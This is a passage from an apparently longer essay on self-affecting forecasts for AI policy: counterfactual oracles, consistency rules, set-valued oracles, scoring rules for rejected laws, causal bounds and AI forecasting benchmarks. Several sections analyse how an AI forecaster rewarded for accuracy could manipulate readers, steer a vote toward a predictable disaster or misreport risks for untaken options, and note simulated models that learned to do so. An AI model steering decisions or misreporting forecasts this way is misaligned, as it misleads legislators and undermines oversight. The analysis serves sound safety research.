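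The method also has to learn how people react by publishing forecasts many times and recording what happens, but a legislature might vote on a compute cap only once. After 10,000 rounds, one term in Perdomo's error bound is still about 7 percentage points even for a single calibration check at 95% confidence, which is more than the difference between 3.7% and 7.4%.

Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, and suggests rethinking what predictions are for rather than settling for calibration. One possibility is to score forecasts partly by the outcomes they bring about. That may suit a hospital that predicts illness to prevent it, but in a Scientist AI it would reintroduce the goals that consequence-invariant training is meant to keep out.

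Scoring published forecasts on accuracy alone would not be neutral either. A disaster with a 3.7% chance produces an average squared error of at least 0.036, and one with a 7.4% chance at least 0.069, so a forecaster scored this way would do better by triggering the cap. The cap is also the safer outcome here, but the forecaster could score even better if disaster were certain, because its error could then be zero.

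The pair of intervention forecasts avoids the problem. If the forecaster announces a risk of 3.7% with a cap and 7.4% without one, both figures stay true whichever way the vote goes, because each assumes a particular result. The forecaster doesn't need to predict the vote, whereas producing a self-consistent single number requires a good model of the legislature as well as a good model of AI.

This works only if the forecast affects the risk through the vote alone, but AI companies can read forecasts too. Suppose the forecast makes the cap look effective, so they expect it to pass and rush to finish large training runs first. Say the rush adds 0.2 points to the risk for each percentage point of difference between the two published figures. Because the rush comes before the vote, it adds the same amount with or without a cap. A published difference of 3.7 points adds about 0.7 points, so the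 true figures become 4.4% and 8.1%. The forecaster could publish those figures instead, and they would be self-consistent because their difference is still 3.7 points.

Companies might also move abroad, which would weaken the cap but make no difference without one. Suppose the risk with a cap is 3.7% if they stay and 4.5% if they leave. Suppose also that they leave if the published risk with a cap is below 4%, because they then expect the cap to pass. Publishing 3.7% would make them leave, so the risk would be 4.5%, while publishing 4.5% would keep them at home, so the risk would be 3.7%. The pair of forecasts then has the same defect as the single number, though it is less serious because the cap is still clearly less risky in every case.

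Researchers studying question-answering AI have proposed three remedies for forecasts that affect their own outcomes. They have not applied any of these remedies to a vote on a law, so the compute-cap calculations below extend their work.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, design an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, to answer as though nobody will read what it says. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic program then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore can't gain anything by manipulating its readers, and it gets the most reward by predicting what will happen if its answer is erased.

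One test of the idea used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 with no published prediction therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6 and people read it. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero for predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not for published ones. The self-consistent prediction for that company, meaning the one that would come true if published, is 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

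The 2025 proposal for the Scientist AI includes a version of this without real erasures. Users could ask how likely an event would be if the system's answer were deleted immediately, or if officials took a fixed precaution regardless of the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise confines the erasures to the model that the AI uses for planning. It also points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to prevent what they predict.

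By that standard, the unread answer does well in the cap example. If the legislature passes no cap when it has no forecast, the unread answer is 7.4%. Announcing this figure leads to a cap, which lowers the risk to 3.7%, so the forecast turns out to be too high, as its readers would have hoped.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to the unread answer, which assumes that the person asking never learns it. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes a situation that she isn't in.

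The objection holds if a legislator takes 7.4% as the risk she now faces. It is less convincing if the forecast states its assumption, because 7.4% is then the risk of passing no cap, which she needs to know. A forecast about an option she may reject has to describe a world that may never exist. The more practical problem is that this question gives her only one of the two figures. She could get the other by asking about a world where the cap is in place and nobody reads the forecast, but both answers would leave out how the companies respond to publication. In the rushing example, she would be told 3.7% and 7.4% when the true figures were 4.4% and 8.1%.

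The condition "nobody reads the answer" is also unclear for a legislature with many advisers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. If several predictors trained on similar data give similar forecasts, erasing one forecast changes very little. The condition would be better defined if it meant that nobody reads any forecast, but legislatures do read forecasts.

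Another idea in their paper may be more useful here. Some questions have the same best answer whether or not the oracle's reply is published. "Which option has the lower risk?" is one of these in every version of the example so far, because the answer is the cap even if companies rush or move abroad. When publication changes the figures but not their order, a legislator can rely on the order, but she would still need the figures to decide whether the reduction in risk justified the drawbacks.

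### The consistency rule

Bengio and colleagues take the reader's reaction into account instead of assuming it away. Their 2026 paper states a consistency rule for released forecasts:

q = Q(y | x, do(A = q))

As before, A is the released answer and q is its value. Under the rule, q must be a number that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effects of releasing it. For example, a published price forecast should match the price that results after traders see it.

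The rule may have several solutions or none, but the authors argue that this doesn't make the predictor ambiguous. The question "What is the risk if the system releases 5%?" has one answer, as does the same question about any other number. Only the scaffold has to choose, when it decides which number to release. If there are several solutions, it picks one by explicit, audited criteria. If there are none, it can release a number that roughly minimizes the gap between the announced risk and the resulting risk.

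In the cap example there are none. Assuming that forecasts have one decimal place, the mismatches are as follows.

| Announced risk | Result of the vote | Resulting risk | Mismatch (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | No cap | 7.4% | 3.7 |
| 5.0% | No cap | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| 5.1% | Cap | 3.7% | 1.4 |
| 7.4% | Cap | 3.7% | 3.7 |

The mismatch is smallest at 5.1%, just above the legislature's threshold, so the scaffold would release that figure and the cap would pass. But 5.1% is neither the risk with a cap nor the risk without one, and its only merit is that any other figure would be further off.

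The cap passes in this case because 5% is closer to 3.7% than to 7.4%. If the threshold were 6%, the smallest mismatch would be at 6.0%, and the cap would fail. The unit of measurement can also matter. With a threshold of 5.4%, the rule leads to a cap if the scaffold measures the mismatch in percentage points, but not if it uses log-odds, the unit the design uses for harm. An auditor could easily approve either unit as a technical detail without realizing that the choice decides the vote.

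A harmful cap creates the opposite problem, because two different forecasts can both be accurate. Suppose the cap drives training into hidden facilities, so that the risk of disaster is 3.7% without it and 7.4% with it, and the legislature still passes it if the announced risk is above 5%. A forecast of 3.7% would be accurate because the legislature would not pass the cap, and a forecast of 7.4% would be accurate because it would. The higher forecast would bring in a harmful law, and the disaster rate afterwards would appear to confirm the forecast.

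Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to choose the solution with the lower predicted probability of harm, which is 3.7%. This seems like the right result, and the criterion can at least be inspected. But the scaffold would still have decided the vote, using a criterion that counts only the specified harm. A legislator who was told only "3.7%" wouldn't know that the system had compared two futures and chosen one.

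These difficulties come from asking about disaster without specifying the law. The rule works much better if the question includes the option:

q = Q(disaster | do(cap), do(A = q))

If the forecast affects the risk only through the vote, the question about the original cap has exactly one solution, 3.7%, and the matching question with do(no cap) gives 7.4%, so there is only one pair of figures the scaffold can return. If companies also react to publication, the scaffold has to find both figures together, because the reaction may depend on the difference between them. When companies rush their training, the solution is 4.4% with the cap and 8.1% without it. When they suddenly move abroad, the figure for the cap has no solution, and the scaffold again has to look for the smallest mismatch.

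### Answering with a set

Heitzig is concerned about an oracle choosing among several self-fulfilling forecasts. In the paper's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, so 10%, 80% and 90% would each become accurate if announced. Whichever number the oracle picks, it influences the founder's future for reasons that didn't come from her question. A capable system might learn to exploit whatever rule it used for picking. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

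The rule needs some care. It isn't enough for the outcome to fall inside the announced set, because "between 0% and 100%" always passes that test. Heitzig starts from the observation that a reader who is given several numbers may settle on some of them and act as if those were the whole answer. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, be the probability if it announces nothing. Heitzig calls C strongly self-consistent if

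C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The answer C contains exactly the probabilities that result when readers act on some subset of C, including the empty set. The answer therefore remains correct whichever subset readers act on, and every probability in it can come about.

There may be many such sets, and the oracle reports the smallest. To show that a smallest one always exists, Heitzig defines an operation F that takes a set and returns the outcomes of all its parts. A strongly self-consistent set is then one that F leaves unchanged. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C). By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, any operation with this property has a least fixed point, which is an unchanged set contained in all the others. The theorem doesn't require continuity, so it still applies when there is a sudden jump at 5%. In simple cases, the oracle can find the set by starting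 from ∅ and applying F until nothing changes.

To apply this to the original, helpful cap, we need the legislature's reaction to each possible announcement.

| Announcement | Result of the vote | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | No cap | 7.4% |
| 7.4% | Cap | 3.7% |
| 3.7% | No cap | 7.4% |
| Both figures | Either | 3.7% or 7.4% |

Applying F to the empty set gives {7.4%}. The subsets of {7.4%} are the empty set, which leads to 7.4%, and {7.4%}, which leads to a cap and so to 3.7%. The second application of F gives {3.7%, 7.4%}. Every announcement that can be made from this set leads to 3.7% or 7.4%, so the process stops at the least fixed point, which contains exactly the two intervention forecasts.

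Heitzig defined strong self-consistency and proposed using Knaster and Tarski's theorem and iterating from the empty set to find the oracle's answer. The voting rule and the match with the intervention forecasts are specific to this application, and the match depends on assumptions about the legislature. For example, if members who saw both figures passed the cap with probability one half, the set would include a third number, 5.55%.

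Even when the numbers match, the set doesn't show which figure goes with which law. In the harmful-cap example, there is no cap without a forecast, and the risk is 3.7%. Announcing 3.7% changes nothing, so the least fixed point is just {3.7%}, and the legislator gets no figure for the cap. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that includes every number that would come true if announced. For the harmful cap, this gives {3.7%, 7.4%}, the same answer as for the helpful cap, even though the harmful cap doubles the risk and the helpful one halves it.

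Heitzig prefers intervals for simple questions because they are easier to report and compute. The interval for the helpful cap would run from 3.7% to 7.4%. A legislator can choose which end of it applies, but she would probably read it as ordinary uncertainty about a risk she can't control.

The sets can also be awkward or very wide. In a numerical version of the startup example, the founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle makes no forecast. The smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered points above that. It leaves out 80% and 90% because a process that starts from 40% never reaches them. The even-handed version includes them but runs from 10% to 90%.

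For a legislature, the construction seems more useful when applied within each option than as a replacement for the options. If companies move abroad whenever the published risk with a cap is below 4%, the set is {3.7%, 4.5%} with a cap and {7.4%} without one. An adviser could report that the risk is 7.4% without a cap and either 3.7% or 4.5% with one, depending on whether companies leave. Each number then stays labelled with its option, and the scaffold doesn't have to choose between 3.7% and 4.5%.

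Heitzig suggests that the construction could give the Scientist AI's scaffold a way to break ties without discretion, but notes that the scaffold as designed releases one output rather than a set. Someone would also have to estimate f for every announcement the system considers. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because we can observe an outcome only for the announcement that is made. The legislature reads one forecast and votes once, so we can only guess how companies would have reacted to a different forecast.

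## Theory of checking forecasts for laws that are never passed

A single vote also limits how well anyone can check the forecasts. A predictor might give a legislator separate forecasts for a compute cap, an agent licence, a pause and no new law, but she will only see an outcome for the option the legislature adopts. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare this to running one prediction market for each option and learning the result in only one of them.

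Scoring a forecaster only on the option that is adopted can reward it for making wrong forecasts about the other options. These errors would matter less if they were random.

### What scoring the enacted law rewards

Suppose law A would leave a 40% risk of disaster and law B a 99% risk, and the legislature passes whichever law has the lower reported risk. The forecaster has correct estimates of both risks and is scored on its forecast for the law that passes. The score is the squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

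If the forecaster is honest, law A passes and the average error is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If it reports 100% for law A, law B passes and the average error is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099.

| Reported risk, law A | Reported risk, law B | Law passed | Average squared error | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99% | A | 0.2400 | 40% |
| 100% | 99% | B | 0.0099 | 99% |

The lie cuts the forecaster's error by a factor of 24 because a near-certain disaster is easy to predict. It also more than doubles the risk, and because law A never passes, no outcome can show that it was false.

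Changing the formula for the error doesn't help much. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved a general result about symmetric scoring rules, which treat disaster and no disaster alike. If the legislature always passes the law that looks best, no symmetric rule can ensure that a lone forecaster does best by being honest, even about the best law. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains and builds on their result.

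An asymmetric rule can work. Chen and colleagues suggest giving an expert a share of the profit from the investment it recommends, and a legislature could reward the forecaster more whenever no disaster happened. The forecaster's expected reward would then be higher if the safer law passed. But this rule would give the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which the Scientist AI is designed not to have, and someone would have to decide in advance how much each outcome was worth.

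The incentive to mislead doesn't always favour the more predictable option. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and pays an expert for improving on an earlier forecast. That forecast gave solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which she believes is the worse investment, and she earns 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

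### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts for every option are the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker must also divide the score by that chance:

penalty = squared error / probability of passing the law that passed

Suppose the legislature passes the better-looking law with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. An honest forecaster's average penalty is 0.99 × (0.24 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.0099 / 0.01) = 0.2499. The probabilities cancel, so each law counts fully however unlikely it is to pass. Reporting 100% for law A now gives an average error of 0.6 on that law and raises the total to 0.6099. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for more when marked, students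 have no reason to neglect any of them.

But the legislature has to be willing to pass law B. A 1% chance of passing it raises the overall risk from 40% to 40.6%. A smaller chance would add less risk but make the score noisier, because the score multiplies the error by 1,000 when a law with a one-in-a-thousand chance passes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a promise to take a bad option at random may not be credible.

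Governments sometimes use lotteries. In 2008, Oregon held one for a limited number of places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Lawmakers might accept a similar draw to decide which regions introduce an agent licence first. They seem unlikely to draw lots over a worldwide pause, and even if they did, one draw would give only one noisy score.

Even though real votes are unpredictable, a legislature cannot skip the lottery and instead divide the forecaster's score by the estimated chance that the law passes. An unpredictable vote leaves in place the link between danger and the law, which a lottery would break. In the compute-cap example, caps pass mostly when danger is high, so a forecaster scored on the worlds with caps does best by reporting 8.0%, the observational figure, when the legislator needs 3.7%.

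### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes a remedy that needs no lottery. Two forecasters assess both laws, and each one's score is its accuracy on the enacted law minus its rival's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the legislature to law B, because its rival can predict law B just as easily. The legislature uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each law, so one forecaster can't block law A by exaggerating its risk. If one reports 100% for law A and the other reports 40%, law A passes and the first forecaster loses, because its average error is 0.60 and its rival's is 0.24.

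Hudson proves that if both forecasters know the true probabilities, the best law passes in every equilibrium and the forecast for it is honest. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones like this one have that property. A small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes gave results in line with the theory. Models that could improve their scores by influencing the decision learned to do so, and their forecasts across all actions improved early on and then got much worse, while the forecasts of models trained against a rival kept improving.

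The guarantee is weak for the law that doesn't pass. Both forecasters could report 50% for law B instead of 99%, and neither would gain by correcting it, because law A would still pass. The legislature would choose correctly, but a member weighing law A's drawbacks would think it lowered the risk by 10 percentage points compared with law B, when the real figure is 59. A small chance of choosing by lottery among the laws the legislature would be content to pass would secure honest forecasts for those laws, but not for one as bad as law B. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) still say that the accuracy of forecasts for untaken actions can't be evaluated.

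### Track records and the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues can reply that their predictor never trains on such scores. It is trained to match the posterior given a fixed dataset, and that posterior defines a correct forecast for a rejected law just as it does for an enacted one. A false forecast of 100% for law A would therefore count as an error in training whichever law passed.

This is a good answer for training, but it doesn't cover people who choose between finished predictors. Under the design, developers may not pick a version by its accuracy after release, but a legislature or a funder still can. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways steering can arise without anyone training for it.

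Suppose two companies' predictors have advised different parliaments on a hundred choices like the one between laws A and B. One predictor is honest, and the other has a flaw that makes it report 100% for law A every time. The average error is about 0.24 for the honest predictor and 0.01 for the flawed one, so if a third parliament buys the predictor with the better record, it gets the flawed one. If other developers then copy the product that sells, the flaw spreads, although nobody meant to deceive anyone.

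Buyers can reduce the problem by comparing predictors only on the same enacted laws. The two predictors would then tie on law B, as they would in Hudson's contest. Backtests are safer still, because they rely on old cases, which a new predictor can't have influenced. Developers would also have to avoid using sales to choose which version to build on, since sales would partly reflect the same misleading record.

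### What data alone can settle

Even if every forecaster were honest, the records might not show which one was right. Suppose we had unlimited data from worlds like the one in the compute-cap example, but made no assumptions about what causes what. The risk under a cap has two parts:

P(disaster | do(cap)) = P(cap passes, and disaster happens under it) + P(cap fails, and disaster would have happened under one)

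The records give the first part, which is 0.0247. The second part concerns the 69% of worlds where the cap failed, and no record says what a cap would have done in them. It could be as low as 0, if a cap would have prevented every disaster there, or as high as 0.69, if a cap would always have led to disaster. So

0.0247 ≤ P(disaster | do(cap)) ≤ 0.0247 + 0.69 = 0.7147

The risk under a cap is somewhere between 2.5% and 71.5%. By the same reasoning, the risk without one is between 2.5% and 33.5% (0.0246 + 0.31 = 0.3346). The cap might therefore lower the risk by as much as 31 percentage points or raise it by as much as 69.

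The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the effect is exactly 100 percentage points wide, so it always includes zero. More data of the same kind can't narrow it. If one predictor puts the risk under a cap at 3.7% and another puts it at 60%, they could both be consistent with every record.

Assumptions about causes narrow the range. If a cap never causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, then among the worlds without a cap, disaster could have happened under a cap only in those where it happened anyway. Those worlds have a total probability of 0.0246, so the upper bound falls to 0.0493 and the range becomes 2.5% to 4.9%. But opponents who expect a cap to drive training into hidden facilities would reject that assumption, and the records can't prove them wrong.

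A lottery narrows the range without assuming that the cap is harmless. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl worked out the tightest bounds for trials in which treatment is assigned at random but some people don't comply. They classified cases by how each would turn out with and without the treatment, and Bengio and colleagues use the same approach to sketch a way to add do() to their language. Suppose a lottery decides which of many states vote on a cap, 80% of those states pass one, and no other state has one. If a cap affects only the state that passes it, the risk with no cap can be measured exactly from the states without a vote. The range for the risk under a cap would be 20 points wide instead of 69.

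All these ranges assume exact frequencies from many comparable cases, which no legislature has. A forecast as precise as 3.7% gets most of its precision from assumptions about how the cap works, and the available checks only partly test those assumptions.

### Coherence across related questions

A checker can test whether a predictor's answers fit together without waiting for any outcome. For observational forecasts, the law of total probability requires that

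P(disaster) = P(cap) × P(disaster | cap) + P(no cap) × P(disaster | no cap)

In the example, the overall risk of 4.93% equals 0.31 × 7.97% + 0.69 × 3.57%, as it should. If a predictor gave the same four figures but put the overall risk at 10%, at least one of its answers would be wrong.

Intervention forecasts don't have to satisfy this identity. Putting 3.7% and 7.4% into it gives 6.3%, which fails the check even though both figures are correct. A checker who applied it would reject a predictor that was right and accept one that answered do(cap) questions with observational figures. Intervention forecasts should instead be checked against the earlier calculation of the 3.7%, which gives high danger a weight of 0.3 with or without a cap. A predictor that treated the cap as evidence of danger would answer 8.0% and fail. The bounds provide another test. If a predictor puts the chance that a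 cap passes and disaster follows at 2.5%, it can't coherently put the risk under do(cap) at 2%.

Coherence checks miss any error that a predictor makes consistently. A predictor that wrongly estimates that a cap removes 90% of the risk will pass if all its other answers fit that estimate.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more coherent language models are also more accurate. They ran ten kinds of check and measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, violated the total-probability identity in 47% of cases built from forecasting-site questions and 45% of those built from news articles. A case counted as a violation if the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

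Models that came closer to satisfying the rule P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) also forecast better, with correlations of 0.92 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 for the news questions. The total-probability identity, the most natural check for a policy forecast, was an unreliable sign of accuracy. Its correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and on how the researchers measured violations. Paleka and colleagues also note that a model can pass this check by answering 50% to everything. When they adjusted a model's answers to satisfy a check, the answers became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate.

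Newer models do better on simple cases. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models reliably handled structures such as mutually exclusive events. But *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which collected 365,100 answers about stock prices from 15 models, found that answers were less coherent when the questions had more complex logical relations, even for models that did well on simpler questions. The results also varied strongly with how the researchers asked for the forecasts. Questions about a cap, evasion, foreign responses and disaster are closely related, so good results on simple checks are weak evidence that a model will answer them coherently.

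Several studies summarized in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) found that training can also reduce violations. That may improve the forecasts, but it makes the checks less informative, because a model trained to be coherent can pass them without being more accurate. The same would apply to the Scientist AI, since Bengio and colleagues intend to train it by removing inconsistencies. They suggest further tests that use paraphrases, translations and contradictions, and that compare a claim with a report of someone making it. For the cap, a tester could check whether the risk estimate changes when the question is in French, or whether the model gives "the cap failed" the same probability as "an industry economist said the cap failed".

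### Results from laws that pass

Once enough laws are in force, a checker can compare forecasts with outcomes. This catches general overconfidence, such as a predictor whose 90% forecasts of company compliance come true only 60% of the time. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for rejected laws, unless those laws would work through mechanisms similar to those of the enacted ones.

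The comparison can also penalize a correct forecast. If a predictor correctly gives 3.7% for do(cap), disaster will follow 8.0% of the caps that pass, because caps pass mostly in dangerous worlds. The predictor will look much too optimistic, and one that gives 8.0% for do(cap) will look perfect. A checker should therefore also ask for the observational forecast, given that the cap has passed, and compare that with the outcomes.

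Even this test is slow for rare disasters. A checker would need about 250 independent caps with known results to distinguish a true rate of 3.7% from one of 7.4%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More common outcomes, such as security incidents or relocated data centres, would give usable results much sooner.

If jurisdictions adopt a law at different times, a checker can do better by comparing changes in incidents instead of totals. Suppose states that adopt an agent licence go from 10 serious incidents a year to 9, while the others go from 6 to 8. The licence appears to have prevented 3 incidents a year, because the total fell by 1 in the licensed states and rose by 2 in the others. Comparing only the final totals would make the licence look useless, since the licensed states still have more incidents. More dangerous states may be more likely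 to pass laws, but comparing changes removes the resulting error as long as the difference in danger stays constant.

Comparing states with and without the licence doesn't remove the error if states pass licences because they expect danger to rise soon. The comparison also fails if the law affects neighbouring states. Suppose one of the incidents in the unlicensed states involved a developer that had moved there to avoid the licence. Without the law, the two groups would have had 11 and 7 incidents, or 18 in total, and with it they had 17. The licence prevented one incident, not the three the comparison suggests. Developers can easily move training runs across borders, so the method would probably suit agent licences better than compute caps. It can't assess a worldwide pause, which leaves no unaffected country for comparison.

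### Early indicators

Some consequences of a law appear years before any disaster would. In the earlier example, suppose the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the deterrence model over the evasion model, so that the forecast with a cap is 4.3%. Suppose also that the probability of large training runs moving abroad within a year is 0.1 under the deterrence model and 0.6 under the evasion model. If they move, the odds become 1 to 3 and the forecast rises to 7.3%, which is above the 6% risk without a cap. If they don't, the odds become 4.5 to 1 and the forecast falls to 3.3%.

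Legislators would therefore learn something useful within a year, and could write a review date into the law. They could use the indicator to detect mistakes about how companies respond, but not about later steps, such as whether hidden training is more dangerous. Companies might also behave well only until the review is over.

An indicator that appears only after a law passes gives no direct evidence about the alternatives to that law. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids this problem by scoring experts on a measurable proxy for each option's consequences. The scores then don't depend on which option the decision maker picks, so the decision maker doesn't need to choose by lottery. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats such proxies as interchangeable with lotteries, compensation payments and zero-sum scores, because all of them stop the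 advice from determining what can be scored.

A legislature could hire engineers to look for loopholes in every draft AI law before the vote, and have the predictor forecast how many they would find. Each forecast could then be checked against a result, even if the draft never passed. The test would show how well the predictor forecasts loopholes, though a draft with few loopholes could still leave a high risk of disaster.

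### Auditing the causal chain

The Scientist AI is meant to provide the hidden statements behind a forecast and a probability for each. An auditor could catch a factual error, such as an outdated count of data centres, or notice that no scenario includes developers renting computing power abroad.

Small errors in a long chain are harder to see. If a disaster requires five steps and the predictor gives each a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, the forecast probability of the disaster is 33%. If the true probability of each step is 0.7, the forecast should be 17%. An auditor might find 0.8 reasonable at every step and accept a forecast almost twice as high as it should be.

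The stated chain might also leave out something the network has learned. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalize a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion, because it would break the consistency rules. But they acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs that it can't express as statements, and no audit of the stated chain would find those.

A second AI could help find omissions. Hudson and colleagues design a contest in which one AI chooses which outcomes to present separately, and another earns a reward if dividing them more finely changes the decision. In their example, a company installs new software if the forecast has one category for all failures, but keeps its old software if the forecast separates minor failures from major ones. For a compute cap, the second AI could divide "no disaster before 2032" into "no disaster" and "disaster soon afterwards", which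 would show whether the cap only delays a disaster. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can achieve the same result in general with a single AI. The contest still finds only distinctions that at least one of the two AIs knows about.

### The optimizer's curse

The forecast for the winning law is likely to be too favourable even if the predictor has no bias. Each forecast may be right on average, but the lowest one is more likely to have an error in the favourable direction. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It also explains the misleading result of the search through 10,000 draft laws.

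In that example, the lowest of four forecasts averaged 4.5% when every true risk was 5%. If the four options are a cap, a licence, a pause and no new law, and the one with the lowest forecast is adopted, the forecasts for the three rejected options average 5.2%. A checker who saw results only for adopted options might conclude that the predictor was half a percentage point too optimistic and raise all its forecasts. That would correct the forecast for the adopted option but move the forecasts for the rejected options further above the true risk.

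The effect is stronger for an option that is hard to forecast. If the error is 2 points for the pause, which has no precedent, and 0.2 points for the others, the pause looks safest almost half the time, although it is no better than the rest. When it does look safest, its forecast averages about 3.3%. The noise makes drastic laws more likely to look safest because of forecast error, but it doesn't consistently favour them, since the pause also looks like the worst option almost half the time.

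Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each forecast toward the value expected beforehand, and to move noisier forecasts further. If the true risks of draft laws vary around 5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the forecast errors have the same standard deviation, a forecast of 3.5% should become 4.25%.

An exact posterior already includes this correction, because it combines the evidence with starting assumptions. If a Scientist AI computed its posterior exactly from correct starting assumptions, the law with the best forecast would not, on average, do worse than forecast. The curse would return if the AI made errors in approximating the posterior or if its starting assumptions suited laws badly. Developers could estimate part of the approximation error by training several predictors on the same data and comparing their forecasts for each draft, including the rejected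 ones, though this would miss errors that all the predictors shared.

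## Experiments that test AI forecasts against measured policy effects

Smith and Winkler's correction requires an estimate of the usual size of the forecaster's errors. Nobody can measure a forecast's error for a law that never passes, but researchers have measured the effects of many smaller policies, and a tester can ask an AI model to predict those measurements. The experiments below tested ordinary language models, or programs built around them, not a Scientist AI.

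### Ordinary forecasting questions

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on unconditional questions, which ask what will happen with no "if" attached. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between software bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a legislature couldn't rely on just any AI forecaster.

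The Forecasting Research Institute runs a second test, ForecastBench, which uses only questions about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have learned the answers in training. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

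A legislator can't learn much about a compute cap from these contests, because a newly drafted law has no market price for forecasters to start from. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters had scored worse than that price and none had demonstrably beaten it.

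The contests also mostly ask for unconditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasting first in a list of things that AI forecasters have yet to show they can do. One example is forecasting how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Even a long record of such forecasts would mainly test observational forecasts, because testers would only see what happened after Democrats won, and voters may turn to Democrats when the economy is already in trouble.

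### Comparisons that isolate the effect of a policy

A randomized trial removes this problem by assigning the policy at random. Suppose hundreds of jurisdictions drew lots to decide which would adopt the compute cap from the earlier example. The assignment would not depend on danger, so disaster would follow in 3.7% of jurisdictions with a cap and 7.4% of those without one, matching the two intervention forecasts. The group without a cap shows what would have happened, on average, to the other group if it had not adopted one.

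Without a lottery, the groups usually differ from the start, as they did when caps passed mostly in dangerous worlds. *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of official announcements meant to calm an online controversy. Officials tend to speak when attention is near its peak and about to fall anyway, so a simple comparison counts that fall as an effect of the announcement.

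Governments seldom assign policies by lottery, so economists also look for natural experiments, in which an accident of timing or law makes two groups comparable. If a rule applies only to firms with at least 50 employees, firms with 49 and 51 are probably alike in most other ways. Another example is the comparison described earlier of changes in states with and without an agent licence, a method economists call difference-in-differences. These methods need assumptions that a lottery doesn't, so some of the results used to check forecasts may be wrong.

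A test of forecasting also needs results that came out after the model's training data ended. A model that has read a study can repeat its result, which doesn't help with a law that nobody has tried. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly predicted the results of about 78% of 319 published field experiments, though it may have remembered some of them. Checking the publication date isn't enough, because drafts, conference talks and news stories may have revealed the result earlier, and a model with web access may find it during the test. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives such leaks as a reason to distrust several papers' claims that AI beats superforecasters on questions about past events.

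### Economic trials with results newer than the models

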